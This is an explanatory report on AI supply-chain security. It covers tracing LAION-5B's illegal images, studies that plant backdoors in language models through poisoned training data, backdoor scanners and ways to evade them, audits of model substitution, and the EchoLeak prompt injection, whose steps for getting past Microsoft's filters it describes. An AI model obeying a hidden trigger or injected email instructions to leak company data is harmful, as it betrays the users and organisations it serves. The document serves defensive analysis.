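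Developers can't fix a trained model the same way, by comparing two lists and deleting the influence of a few images from its weights. The sure remedy is to retrain it on clean data, which is expensive, and the original developer may not want to do it. Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed that model from Hugging Face around the time Re-LAION-5B appeared, eight months after the report. By then people had many copies and derivatives. In November 2024, a case study by the child-safety group Thorn for Partnership on AI (2024) found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to produce abusive images in the criminal communities it described.

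Tracing the dataset would show which models were exposed to the illegal images, but not how much the images affected each model's behaviour. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, cautions that the images probably had some influence on what a model could produce, but not necessarily a drastic one. According to Fortune (2023), researchers had previously assumed that models produced such material by combining what they had learned from separate sets of legal images. A model trained on Re-LAION-5B might still be able to do that. An organisation worried about possessing illegal data would need different checks from one worried about what its image generator can produce.

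### Lineage with many parents

Cesarano and Monperrus use LAION-5B to illustrate what they call the traceability gap. Nobody could automate the recommended withdrawal, because no software connected the dataset to the models built from it.

A program usually combines many libraries, so they oversimplify when they say that each derivation in ordinary software, unlike in AI, has a single parent. But a build tool can record those libraries, and in many cases another person can rerun the build to check the record. AI developers often have no such record and no way to check one.

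An AI model can derive from other models and datasets in several ways. Fine-tuning trains a base model on an additional dataset. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model derives from both the larger model and the dataset used for the imitation. Merging combines the weights of several models, each with its own history. Developers also make compressed copies that differ from the original file but often keep its name.

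Merging two fine-tuned image models that have different base models produces a model with eight ancestors, possibly from eight publishers: two fine-tuned parents, two base models, two fine-tuning datasets and two original training datasets. To rule out LAION-5B, a defender has to clear all four datasets, so a single missing record prevents it. If each dataset had a 70% chance of being documented, independently of the others, all four would be documented only 24% of the time. The real figure is far lower, because few uploaders on Hugging Face name any training dataset.

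The companies along the chain also have reasons not to fill the gaps. Cesarano and Monperrus mention trade secrets, data licences that forbid disclosure, and the fear of legal liability. That fear is strongest when a dataset turns out to contain something illegal.

### Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

The illegal images got into LAION-5B by accident, but attackers can also plant data on purpose. LAION had its own hashes ready in 2024 because it had computed them in early 2023, after researchers warned that someone could replace the images behind the links. Cesarano and Monperrus cite that research as showing that an attacker could poison a web-scale dataset for $60.

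Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so an attacker would have needed more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

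The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. These documents were meant to teach the model a harmless backdoor that makes it produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appears. The researchers measured how much the phrase raised the perplexity of the model's text, a score of how unpredictable the text is, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

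The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. It had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but the extra text did not protect it. The researchers think that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

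Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The researchers acknowledge two important limits of the main experiment. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a harmful behaviour might need more examples. The pretrained models also did not go through the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

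### Later tests of the 250-document result

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed both limits in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Several of them work at Anthropic, including two members of the earlier team. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on data containing planted documents, then used clean follow-up training to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by running commands. The backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command, which is much more dangerous than producing gibberish.

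The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model after all its training. A rare trigger is a string that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to get it into the agent's input. An ordinary trigger is text that the victim's own files might contain.

| Planted documents | Share of training data | Trigger | Prompts where the attack worked at least once in 32 tries | Success per try |
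| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 0.00005% | Ordinary | 0% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | Rare | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | Rare | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | Rare | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| About 500,000 | 0.1% | Ordinary | 92.7% | 50.9% |

250 documents were not enough to produce this behaviour, and the smaller models in the study gave the same result. The 2025 figure therefore does not establish how many documents a useful attack on a finished product would need. But a backdoor can survive clean follow-up training, and at the 0.1% share it worked more often in larger models.

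It is less clear whether the number of documents still matters more than their share. Hu and colleagues tested each of the smaller doses only once, and the results are somewhat inconsistent. For example, 50,000 documents with a rare trigger gave 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which had 2.5 times as much training data. Dilution could explain this, but so could chance, since repeated runs at the highest dose ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

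*SilentCall* (2026) supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, at least for fine-tuning. Its 161 runs tested whether poisoned examples could install a backdoor, the hidden use of a software tool, in one 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor reliably, and 750 failed even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, though, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' study.

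The poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' study looked normal, which is the most awkward result for defenders. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After their follow-up training, they never ran the attacker's command in response to 300 ordinary requests. A company that evaluated such a model before buying it would have had no reason to suspect it was poisoned.

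### Checking a model that has no training record

Suppose researchers announce that someone planted documents on a popular website, and an organisation uses a model whose developer has published no list of training data. The organisation can start by comparing dates. The documents can't have affected the model if its training and any later fine-tuning finished before they appeared, and the same is true of any other models in its lineage that contributed weights or training text.

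The organisation can rule out some models by date, such as those trained before the text was planted. For the rest, it can ask the developer, who may not know. Developers who train on Common Crawl could search their copy for that text, but only if they kept it.

If the announcement includes the trigger, the organisation can test for the backdoor by putting the trigger into many prompts. The number of prompts needed depends on how often the trigger works. At the 50.9% success rate in the table, five tries would reveal the backdoor 97% of the time. At 0.07%, a tester would need about 4,300 tries for a 95% chance of activating it at least once, assuming that every prompt is equally likely to work. A few dozen prompts that don't activate a backdoor would therefore rule out only a strong one. A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker, who may get thousands of attempts if many people use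 the model.

### What hashes and signed records prove

A hash can help defenders find copies of a model already known to be poisoned. If nobody has examined the model, its hash gives no information about the training data, because a hash depends only on the bytes in the file.

An outsider cannot check a model's training by repeating it, as they might check ordinary software by rebuilding it, because a second run produces different weights even when nobody has interfered.

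The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 leaves 0, but subtracting 1,000 before adding 4 gives 4. The processors that train a model add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. Each difference changes the weights slightly, which changes the next calculation, and training repeats this over many steps. Changing the driver or the version of the training software can have the same effect.

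A clean rerun would produce a different hash from the original training run whether or not an attacker had secretly altered that run, so an investigator cannot use the mismatch to detect tampering.

A developer can instead publish a signed record of how it trained the model. Existing software standards, such as SLSA and in-toto, provide formats for this. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that these records "relocate" the gap rather than close it. Instead of trusting the file, the customer has to trust whoever signed the record and the computers that produced it. An attacker who controls the training computers can obtain a valid signature for a poisoned model, much as the attacker behind LiteLLM 1.107.0 obtained one for a malicious package.

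Signed records would still have been very useful in the LAION-5B case, where nobody had attacked the developers. An honest record naming the dataset would have let customers search for LAION-5B in December 2023. The record would need to identify the images as well as the list of links, since the images behind a link can change or disappear.

Developers can also reduce how much customers have to take on trust. Steps such as cleaning the data and compressing the finished weights can give the same output every time, so an outsider with the inputs can repeat them and compare hashes. For the training run itself, which this check does not cover, special processors can sign a statement of which program they ran, and statisticians might be able to judge whether a second run is close enough to the first. Cesarano and Monperrus consider both ideas promising, but neither is available at the scale of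 the largest training runs.

They also propose that companies exchange signed statements about lineage that reveal only what is necessary. A developer might confirm that it did not use a certain dataset, without listing the ones it did use. In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits judged in *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* that practical tools for tracing data automatically were "still years away". It also warned that a static list would miss some kinds of tampering, such as an attacker controlling the order in which a model is trained on its data.

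### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Without a reliable training record, defenders can still examine the model itself for signs of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one of the most practical scanners, which relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor.

The scanner first prompts the model with the special markers that normally begin a conversation, which often makes the model reproduce fragments of its training text. It picks out suspicious strings from those fragments and tries each one as a trigger. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer much more predictable. Parts of the trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string. The scanner needs the model's files, but it does no training and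 works without information about what the backdoor does.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) instead compares the changes that fine-tuning made to a model's weights with the changes in clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method for defenders who have no files and can only send text and read replies. The method feeds each reply back to the model as the next prompt, in the hope that the conversation will drift into the trigger.

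| Method | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 models (87.8%) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Comparing fine-tuned weights | The model's files and clean models for comparison | Every backdoored model tested | 2 of 6 clean models at first, 0 of 6 after a correction |
| Feeding replies back | Text in and out | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds, but none at all in one of six models | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models |

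The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and apply to backdoors that always produce the same output. The scanner did less well on six models that wrote insecure code in response to a trigger, where the output varied. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

All the false-alarm rates come from tests on very few clean models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. The rate of 0.17% per round for feeding replies back understates how often that method flags a clean model, because a full test ran for up to 200 rounds. Both false alarms came from Llama-3.2, so the rate per model is probably about one in six.

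The comparison of weights shows how easily a good result can depend on the test set. It wrongly flagged two clean models because they had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes fixed the problem, and the method still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. But the gap between clean and backdoored models was narrower for Qwen models than for the models used to develop the method, and the threshold for Qwen relied on a single clean example.

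Another scanner had trouble recognising clean models at all. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested it on three backdoored and five clean models, and it labelled clean ones "suspicious". During development, a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding text had also set off an alarm. According to the paper, the test was too small to establish how many backdoors the scanner would miss in general.

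Some triggers have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times to test Microsoft's assumption that it would reveal the backdoor, and only one text was related to it. They did not run Microsoft's whole scanner, and more samples might have helped, but the result suggests that scanners built around memorised strings will have trouble detecting triggers based on meaning. The researchers' own method, which compares the suspect model with a second one, made that one text stand out.

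### What a clean scan establishes

The probability that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. Suppose a team believes that 1% of models like its own have a backdoor. If Microsoft's scanner catches 87.8% of backdoored models and raises no false alarms, a clean result reduces the probability to about 0.1%. If a public warning has already led the team to put the probability at 50%, the same result reduces it to about 11%, which most people would consider too high for a model with access to their company's files.

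Both calculations assume that the backdoor resembles the ones in the test. An attacker who has read about the scanner can try to evade it, for example by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and many open-weight models are far larger. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

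A clean scan also can't prove that a model was never trained on data from a tainted source. The planted documents may have been too few to have any effect, as the 250 were in Hu and colleagues' study. A scan for triggers would not detect training on the illegal images in LAION-5B, because they did not create a hidden trigger. An organisation that must know what data went into a model, for legal reasons for example, still needs the developer's records.

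Teams that can't rule out a backdoor can watch for it while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple detectors reading a model's internal activity could recognise when a deliberately backdoored model was about to misbehave. The detectors scored above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%, even when built without examples of the trigger. The experiments were controlled and used known backdoors, and the detectors need access to the model's internals.

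Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent can do. A company can run it in an isolated environment with few permissions, allow only approved commands and require a person to confirm risky ones. These controls can stop an attacker's command whatever the trigger was and wherever the poisoned data came from. They help much less if the backdoor makes the model write subtly flawed code, which a programmer may approve and run somewhere else.

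## Products that run on an undisclosed or changing model

A defender has to know which model a system uses before they can scan the model for backdoors or compare its training dates with the date of a poisoning attack. Many organisations don't know this, because the model is part of a product they bought or runs on a supplier's computers. Some don't know which of their products use AI.

### Finding out where AI is in use

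In Harness' *The AI Security Blind Spot*, 62% of security practitioners said they had no way to tell where large language models were in use across their organisation. Sapio Research surveyed 500 people, 200 in the United States and 100 each in the UK, France and Germany. Harness, which commissioned the survey, sells software for building and securing applications, so it had an interest in an alarming result.

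The figure probably overstates the problem. The survey also asked how security teams look for language models: 63% monitored access controls for AI agents, 59% monitored API traffic, 57% checked with developers and 47% asked the finance department about AI spending. If these percentages cover the whole sample, at least a quarter of respondents said they had no way to find the models but also said they monitored access controls to find them. Many of them presumably meant that their methods were poor. The survey's wording also invited agreement. For example, another statement called shadow AI, meaning AI that staff use without the security team's knowledge, "a gaping chasm" in security.

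In survey results that Harness (2025) announced in November, security staff said that only 34% of developers tell them about an AI project before starting it. Another 53% tell them after starting but before release, and 14% tell them only after release or a security incident.

Two other surveys produced higher figures, but they measured different things. Cycode's *The State of Product Security in the AI Era Report* found that only 19% of organisations had visibility into their AI use. It surveyed more than 400 security chiefs and practitioners, according to Digital IT News' *AI-Generated Code*. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations that Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026), 82% lacked real-time visibility into what their AI does. A team could have a complete list of its models and still lack that visibility. Cycode is a security vendor, and another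 vendor, Miggo Security, commissioned the alliance's report.

*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of the security problems reported in AI projects, found that developers still mostly discussed software rather than models and data. This suggests that models get less attention than code. It is only indirect evidence that organisations lose track of their models, and it doesn't show how many have.

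An organisation can start an inventory of the AI models it uses with records it already has. VentureBeat recommends searching cloud bills for AI services, network logs for downloads from Hugging Face, and computers' settings for access keys to hosted models. A spreadsheet is enough to record each model's name, owner, source and location, how sensitive its data is, and when somebody last checked the entry. These searches find models that the organisation downloads or calls directly, but if a supplier's product uses a model, the network log shows only that a laptop contacted the supplier.

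### Composer 2 and its base model

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, released a model called Composer 2 for long programming tasks. The editor had more than a million daily users, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026). In *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining means training an existing model further, so a specialist could have inferred that Composer 2 had a base model, but the post didn't name it.

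Users soon noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). On 20 March, Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson wrote that about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Dataconomy reproduces his post and quotes Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger, who called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi in the launch post.

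Moonshot confirmed the same day that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation of Composer 2, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in full. It said Cursor used the model through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. The fullest account is Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published later that month. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, after testing candidates on its own code. It then trained the model further, first on data that was mostly code and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the better attempts.

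Customers therefore lacked the base model's name for only about a day, but they learned it because other users had noticed something odd. Cursor might have named Kimi in the technical report anyway, though nothing in the launch post suggested it would. Its next model, Composer 2.5, also uses Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

If someone had published an advisory about Kimi K2.5 on launch day, a customer who searched a careful inventory for "Kimi" would have found only "Cursor" or "Composer 2" and wrongly concluded that the advisory didn't apply. Hugging Face uploaders can name the base model in a tag, but commercial products have no standard place for that information.

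From 20 March, the customer could have made the connection. Its implications would have depended on the kind of threat, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Subject of the advisory | What a Composer 2 customer could conclude | Who could settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious code in the published Kimi K2.5 files | It threatens the computers that load the files, which customers' laptops don't do | Cursor and Fireworks AI |
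| A break-in at Moonshot's own online service | Probably unaffected, because Cursor used Fireworks AI | Cursor |
| A break-in at Fireworks AI | Possibly affected, if customers' requests passed through it | Cursor and Fireworks AI |
| A backdoor in Kimi K2.5's weights | Unknown, because the backdoor may have survived Cursor's training | Cursor, or anyone with access if the trigger is public |

The third case concerns Fireworks AI rather than Kimi itself, though customers learned about both from the same statement. An organisation that records only the base model would have no record of Fireworks AI.

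The backdoor is the hardest case to judge. Cursor's reinforcement learning updated all of the model's parameters, which might have weakened a backdoor. In the experiments on poisoned training data, further clean training gradually weakened one backdoor, but others survived. Robinson's figure of one quarter doesn't help much because it measures computing power, not how much of Kimi's behaviour remains. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power to run the model's attempts at tasks, and only part of the total to change the weights.

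VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* argued that the base model matters less than readers might think because Cursor had added so much training. That may be true of how well Composer 2 writes code, but a flaw in the base model could still have survived the training. Until Cursor had tested its own model, the accurate VEX status would have been "under investigation".

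Customers can ask for this information before they need it. VentureBeat's advice on inventories includes writing model versions and incident notices into supplier contracts. For a product like Composer 2, the contract would also have to cover the base model and the company that hosts it.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

A provider can also replace a model without changing its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on whether 1,000 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version.

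Critics objected that the test contained only prime numbers. This was true of the paper's first version, which used 500 primes and found a much larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* described a test on 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime). The March version almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it wasn't. Neither version could really tell primes from composites, so testing only primes made a change in guessing look like a severe loss of ability.

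The figures of 84% and 51% come from the revised paper, which added 500 composite numbers, so the objection no longer applies in its original form. But the new test had an easy shortcut. The researchers picked the composites at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called only those numbers composite would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. Normal Tech had avoided this shortcut by using composites with no factor below 30. In June, GPT-4 called nearly every number composite, which would score about 50% on its own. The fall to 51% is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 became worse at mathematics.

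The study is good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour changed. When the researchers told the model to reason step by step, its answers averaged 638 characters in March but four in June, because the June version did not follow the instruction and just answered yes or no. Normal Tech reproduced this result. The June version also answered fewer sensitive questions and more often added text that stopped its code from running as written. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, improved on the prime-number test over the same period, from 50% to 76%.

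A change in a model's behaviour can make an earlier exposure check out of date. If researchers publish a prompt that makes a model ignore its safety rules, the prompt may work on one version and fail on the next, or the reverse. An organisation that tried the prompt in March and found that it didn't work would have to try it again if the model had changed by June, but it might not know about the change.

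Developers could call dated versions of GPT-4, or snapshots, through OpenAI's API, and Chen and colleagues compared two of them this way. A developer could pin the March snapshot by name and keep using it for a time. Cesarano and Monperrus write that GPT-4's users had "no version selector to roll back to", which isn't right for developers.

Some model names still include a date, such as OpenAI's `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Dated names help customers check whether a known threat affects them, because an advisory can name the snapshot it applies to. But customers can't compare hashes to confirm that the provider serves the same model under that name, so they have to trust the provider. The name also may not cover hidden instructions or filters that the provider adds around the model. Customers who stay on an old snapshot may also miss improvements that the provider makes only to newer ones.

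Snapshots also expire. In 2023, according to Normal Tech, OpenAI kept them for only a few months and required developers to move to newer ones. A retirement notice gives developers time to test the replacement, but nobody outside the provider can test the old snapshot once it is gone. A company that later wants to know whether an attack would have worked on its system before the change needs its own records of the old snapshot's name and replies.

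### Testing which model a service runs

Customers who don't want to rely on the model name a service gives can test its output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a method that needs only the text the service returns and a trusted copy of the model it is supposed to run.

1. Choose about 25 prompts. The researchers mostly used fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue them.
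2. Run each prompt about ten times on the service and ten times on the trusted copy, with the same settings. One reply isn't enough, because models choose their words partly at random.
3. Take pairs of replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same character. This count is the pair's similarity.
4. Calculate the average similarity within the trusted copy's replies (A), within the service's replies (B), and between the two sets (C). The distance between the two sets is A + B − 2C.
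5. Mix the replies, split them at random into two new sets and calculate the distance again. Repeat this many times to learn how large a distance chance alone can produce. If the real distance is larger than, for example, 99% of the random ones, conclude that the service's output differs from the trusted copy's.

If both sets come from the same model, A, B and C should be almost equal and the distance close to zero. With A at 12, B at 14 and C at 9, the distance would be 8.

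In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed model or watermarked output, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The researchers then audited 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

A failure doesn't prove that a company used a different model. It may have compressed the right one to save money, or made a mistake in its settings. Still, some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 did. Together AI passed every test, even though it had disclosed using compression, which could affect its output. Only one other provider had disclosed a change that could do so. The test may have missed the compression, or Together AI may not have used it on the models tested. Liang co-founded Together AI, but the researchers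 say they shared no results with any provider before publication. The companies have had two years to change their services, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence that the method works.

Nobody outside the provider has a trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-5. A customer who buys access from a reseller can compare its replies with those of the official service. A customer of the official service can save a set of replies on the day it approves the model and compare later replies with them. This second comparison would reveal many unannounced changes, but not what had changed or why.

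In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited resellers that don't document where their model access comes from. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. In 11 of the 24 tests, it identified a different model from the one on sale. On two services, for example, the answers from "GPT-5" were closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

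LLMmap had a 3% false-alarm rate when the researchers tested it on services whose real models they knew. At that rate, about one of 24 services would fail even if all of them ran the models they advertised, so chance is a poor explanation for 11 failures. But in four of the 11, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the one the customer had paid for. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to make those swaps, so some of the mismatches may be routing mistakes or LLMmap errors.

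A correct match can be misleading too. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services, but on a set of medical exam questions the model scored about 37% through the resellers and 84% through Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed this difference.

### Partial substitution and evasion

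A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The auditor runs the claimed model on their own computer and calculates how unlikely it would be to produce each of the service's replies. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the replies more or less unlikely. The test corrects for this shift across the whole batch, then counts the replies that are still far too unlikely. If a batch of 200 contains more than a handful, the service fails.

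The table compares the error rates of the three methods. The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues' trial on known models, where the dishonest services substituted another model on every request. In the last row, a different model answered one request in ten.

| Method | What the auditor needs | False alarms | Substitutions missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao and colleagues' test | A trusted copy or the official service | 4.7% | 18.7% |
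| LLMmap | A database of known models' answers | 3% | 5% |
| API-TAIL, 200 requests | The claimed model's weights | 6.9% at worst among 26 honest services | 1% at the median, but up to 100% |

The older test was much worse at detecting partial substitution than the table suggests. When Mei and colleagues set it to tolerate the same range of honest settings as their own test, it detected none of the cases they tried with 200 requests.

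The misses in the last row depended on which model replaced the real one. API-TAIL detected models from other families almost every time. The hardest to detect was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B. When the old model's replies were long and came from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even if the old model answered a quarter of the requests. Another company's copy of the same old model was much easier to detect. The low detection rate matters for security because the previous release is a likely place to find a weakness that the developer has since fixed.

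The false-alarm rate may not apply to services that add their own instructions to customers' prompts, since none of the 26 honest services was known to do so. One service that did add instructions failed 79% of API-TAIL audits with short replies and 99% of those with long ones, although nothing suggested that it used the wrong model. A customer might still want to know about the added instructions, but the test can't distinguish them from a model substitution.

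A dishonest provider can also prepare for an audit. If the auditor always asks the same unusual questions, the provider can recognise them and send them to the advertised model, while giving everyone else a cheaper one. Mei and colleagues cite 2026 work by others showing that a service can fake a model's fingerprint. Their own test uses ordinary prompts, which should be harder to single out. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists resistance to such countermeasures as a requirement for a good audit, along with low rates of false alarms and misses. None of the error rates in the table comes from a provider trying to avoid detection.

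### Testing for descent

None of these methods would have settled whether Composer 2 came from Kimi K2.5. A test of identity would have found a difference between them, as it usually should after so much further training, but a difference doesn't rule out that one model descends from the other. Even a little training is often enough to produce this result. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model on 1,000 extra examples, and after one pass their test could distinguish it from the original more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

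When Gao and colleagues compared 13 models, models from the same family generally produced more similar text than models of the same size. Their test distinguished the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time, but it always distinguished models from different families. A defender could therefore compare a product's replies with those of several possible base models and see which model's are most similar.

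The closest model would only be a lead to follow up. Related models can be far apart, as some generations of GPT were. Models can also be close without sharing weights, because a developer can train one to imitate another's answers. The imitation would not contain malicious code from the original's files, but it might have picked up some of the original's behaviour.

A model is also harder to identify when tested through a finished product. Composer 2 runs inside Cursor's editor with Cursor's own instructions and tools, and API-TAIL shows that added instructions alone can make a genuine model look like a different one. Cursor could remove the instructions and run a much cleaner comparison, but it doesn't need to because it already knows which model it started from.

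## The EchoLeak prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Microsoft immediately told its customers that it had already fixed the flaw. Organisations that used other companies' assistants had no such assurance, although some of those assistants worked in much the same way.

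EchoLeak was a prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in material that an AI system reads and the system follows them. Defenders had no malicious file to hash and no library version to look up. The attack's success depended on how the model responded to the attacker's text and what the surrounding software then let the model do.

### How an email could extract company data

Aim Labs, the research team at the security company Aim Security, found the flaw. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim Labs' account. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions worded like an ordinary business request. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents as background for its answer. It then followed the attacker's instructions and put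 confidential details into a web address in its reply. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, as it would load a picture, which sent the details to the attacker.

Microsoft had defences at three of these points. A classifier looked for injected instructions in incoming text, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's replies, and a list of approved sites limited where the software could load pictures from. Aim Labs got past all three by wording the email to look harmless to the classifier, using a form of link that the filter didn't recognise, and sending the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list.

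Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration" in a production AI system. The claim is too strong, because the only known use was the researchers' demonstration. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Those attacks usually required the victim to click a link, a step EchoLeak removed.

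### What Microsoft told its customers

| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | Aim Labs builds a working attack and reports it privately to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft reserves a CVE number and starts on a fix |
| May | Microsoft completes the fix on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes its advisory and the record for CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs publishes its research |

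Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. In one way, exposure was easier to check than in any of the earlier cases, because every customer runs the same service and the fix reached all of them without the inventories, scans and upgrades that Log4Shell had required.

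Customers still had to take Microsoft's word for both statements. They couldn't inspect the fix, and they had little way to find out whether someone had stolen their data before May. Copilot's reply would have shown at most what looked like a broken picture, and the outgoing request would have gone to a Microsoft address that office computers contact all day. Customers could have searched old mail for suspicious instructions, but an attacker could phrase them in many ways. Microsoft was much better placed to look, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service.

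The severity scores add little. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database lists it at 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). The ratings differ because Microsoft judged that an attacker could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, and the database's rating assumes neither. GCVE also displays a score from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. On 16 November 2026, EchoLeak's score was 7.2%, higher than about 94% of flaws, a year and a half after Microsoft had fixed the only copy of the service. Attackers may still try the technique, but a security team that prioritized flaws by this score would rank EchoLeak near the top even though it had already been fixed.

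### What the record leaves open for other assistants

The record for CVE-2025-32711 covers only Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company that used a different assistant to read its mail needed to know whether the same technique would work on that assistant, but the record contains no information about this.

VEX statements don't help either, because suppliers write them about a particular CVE number. GCVE lists a VEX file in which Red Hat, a software company, marks one product as not affected by CVE-2025-32711. This is true because the flaw was in Microsoft's service, but the file doesn't show whether any assistant from Red Hat would obey instructions hidden in an email.

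The narrow scope follows from the catalogue's rules. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, products share one number if they share the vulnerable code and should otherwise get separate numbers. When products are vulnerable because of how they use another product, each gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that product, and one number covers them all if there isn't. For prompt injection, the choice depends on whether anyone can securely connect a language model to both private files and strangers' emails. Experts disagree about that, and the rules recommend separate numbers when the answer is uncertain. A defender therefore has to find each product's record individually, if it has one.

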